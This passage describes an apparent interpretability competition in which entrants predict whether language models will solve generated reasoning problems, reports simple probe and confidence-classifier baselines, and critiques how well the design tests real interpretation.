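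For example, the organisers wrote a short program that calculates the answer to one triangle problem from the lengths of the sides. They can change the lengths to produce as many new versions as they like, and check the model's answers automatically. A model that follows sound reasoning should solve most of them, while one that relies on a remembered answer or a shortcut may fail.

The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing. With at least eight models, this would give about 240 test cases. They have tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations predicted the outcome correctly 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain, varying by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively.

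The competition is a demanding test of prediction, since the problems are hard and the answers are hidden, but it is a much weaker test of interpretation. Entrants may use output probabilities and any other statistics about a model's behaviour, as well as its weights and activations, and they don't have to identify a mechanism or predict the effect of an intervention. An entry could therefore win by measuring confidence better, without explaining how the model produces its answers.

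Entrants will also have seen every type of model in the test set during development. A method could do well by learning that one model is generally fragile and another generally robust, just as depth and weight decay predicted the rules of the bracket models without any information about their attention. A baseline given only the model's identity and how the problem has changed would show how much of a winning score comes from this. Comparing the best entries that use activations with the best that use only outputs would then show whether looking inside the models helps. The organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026.
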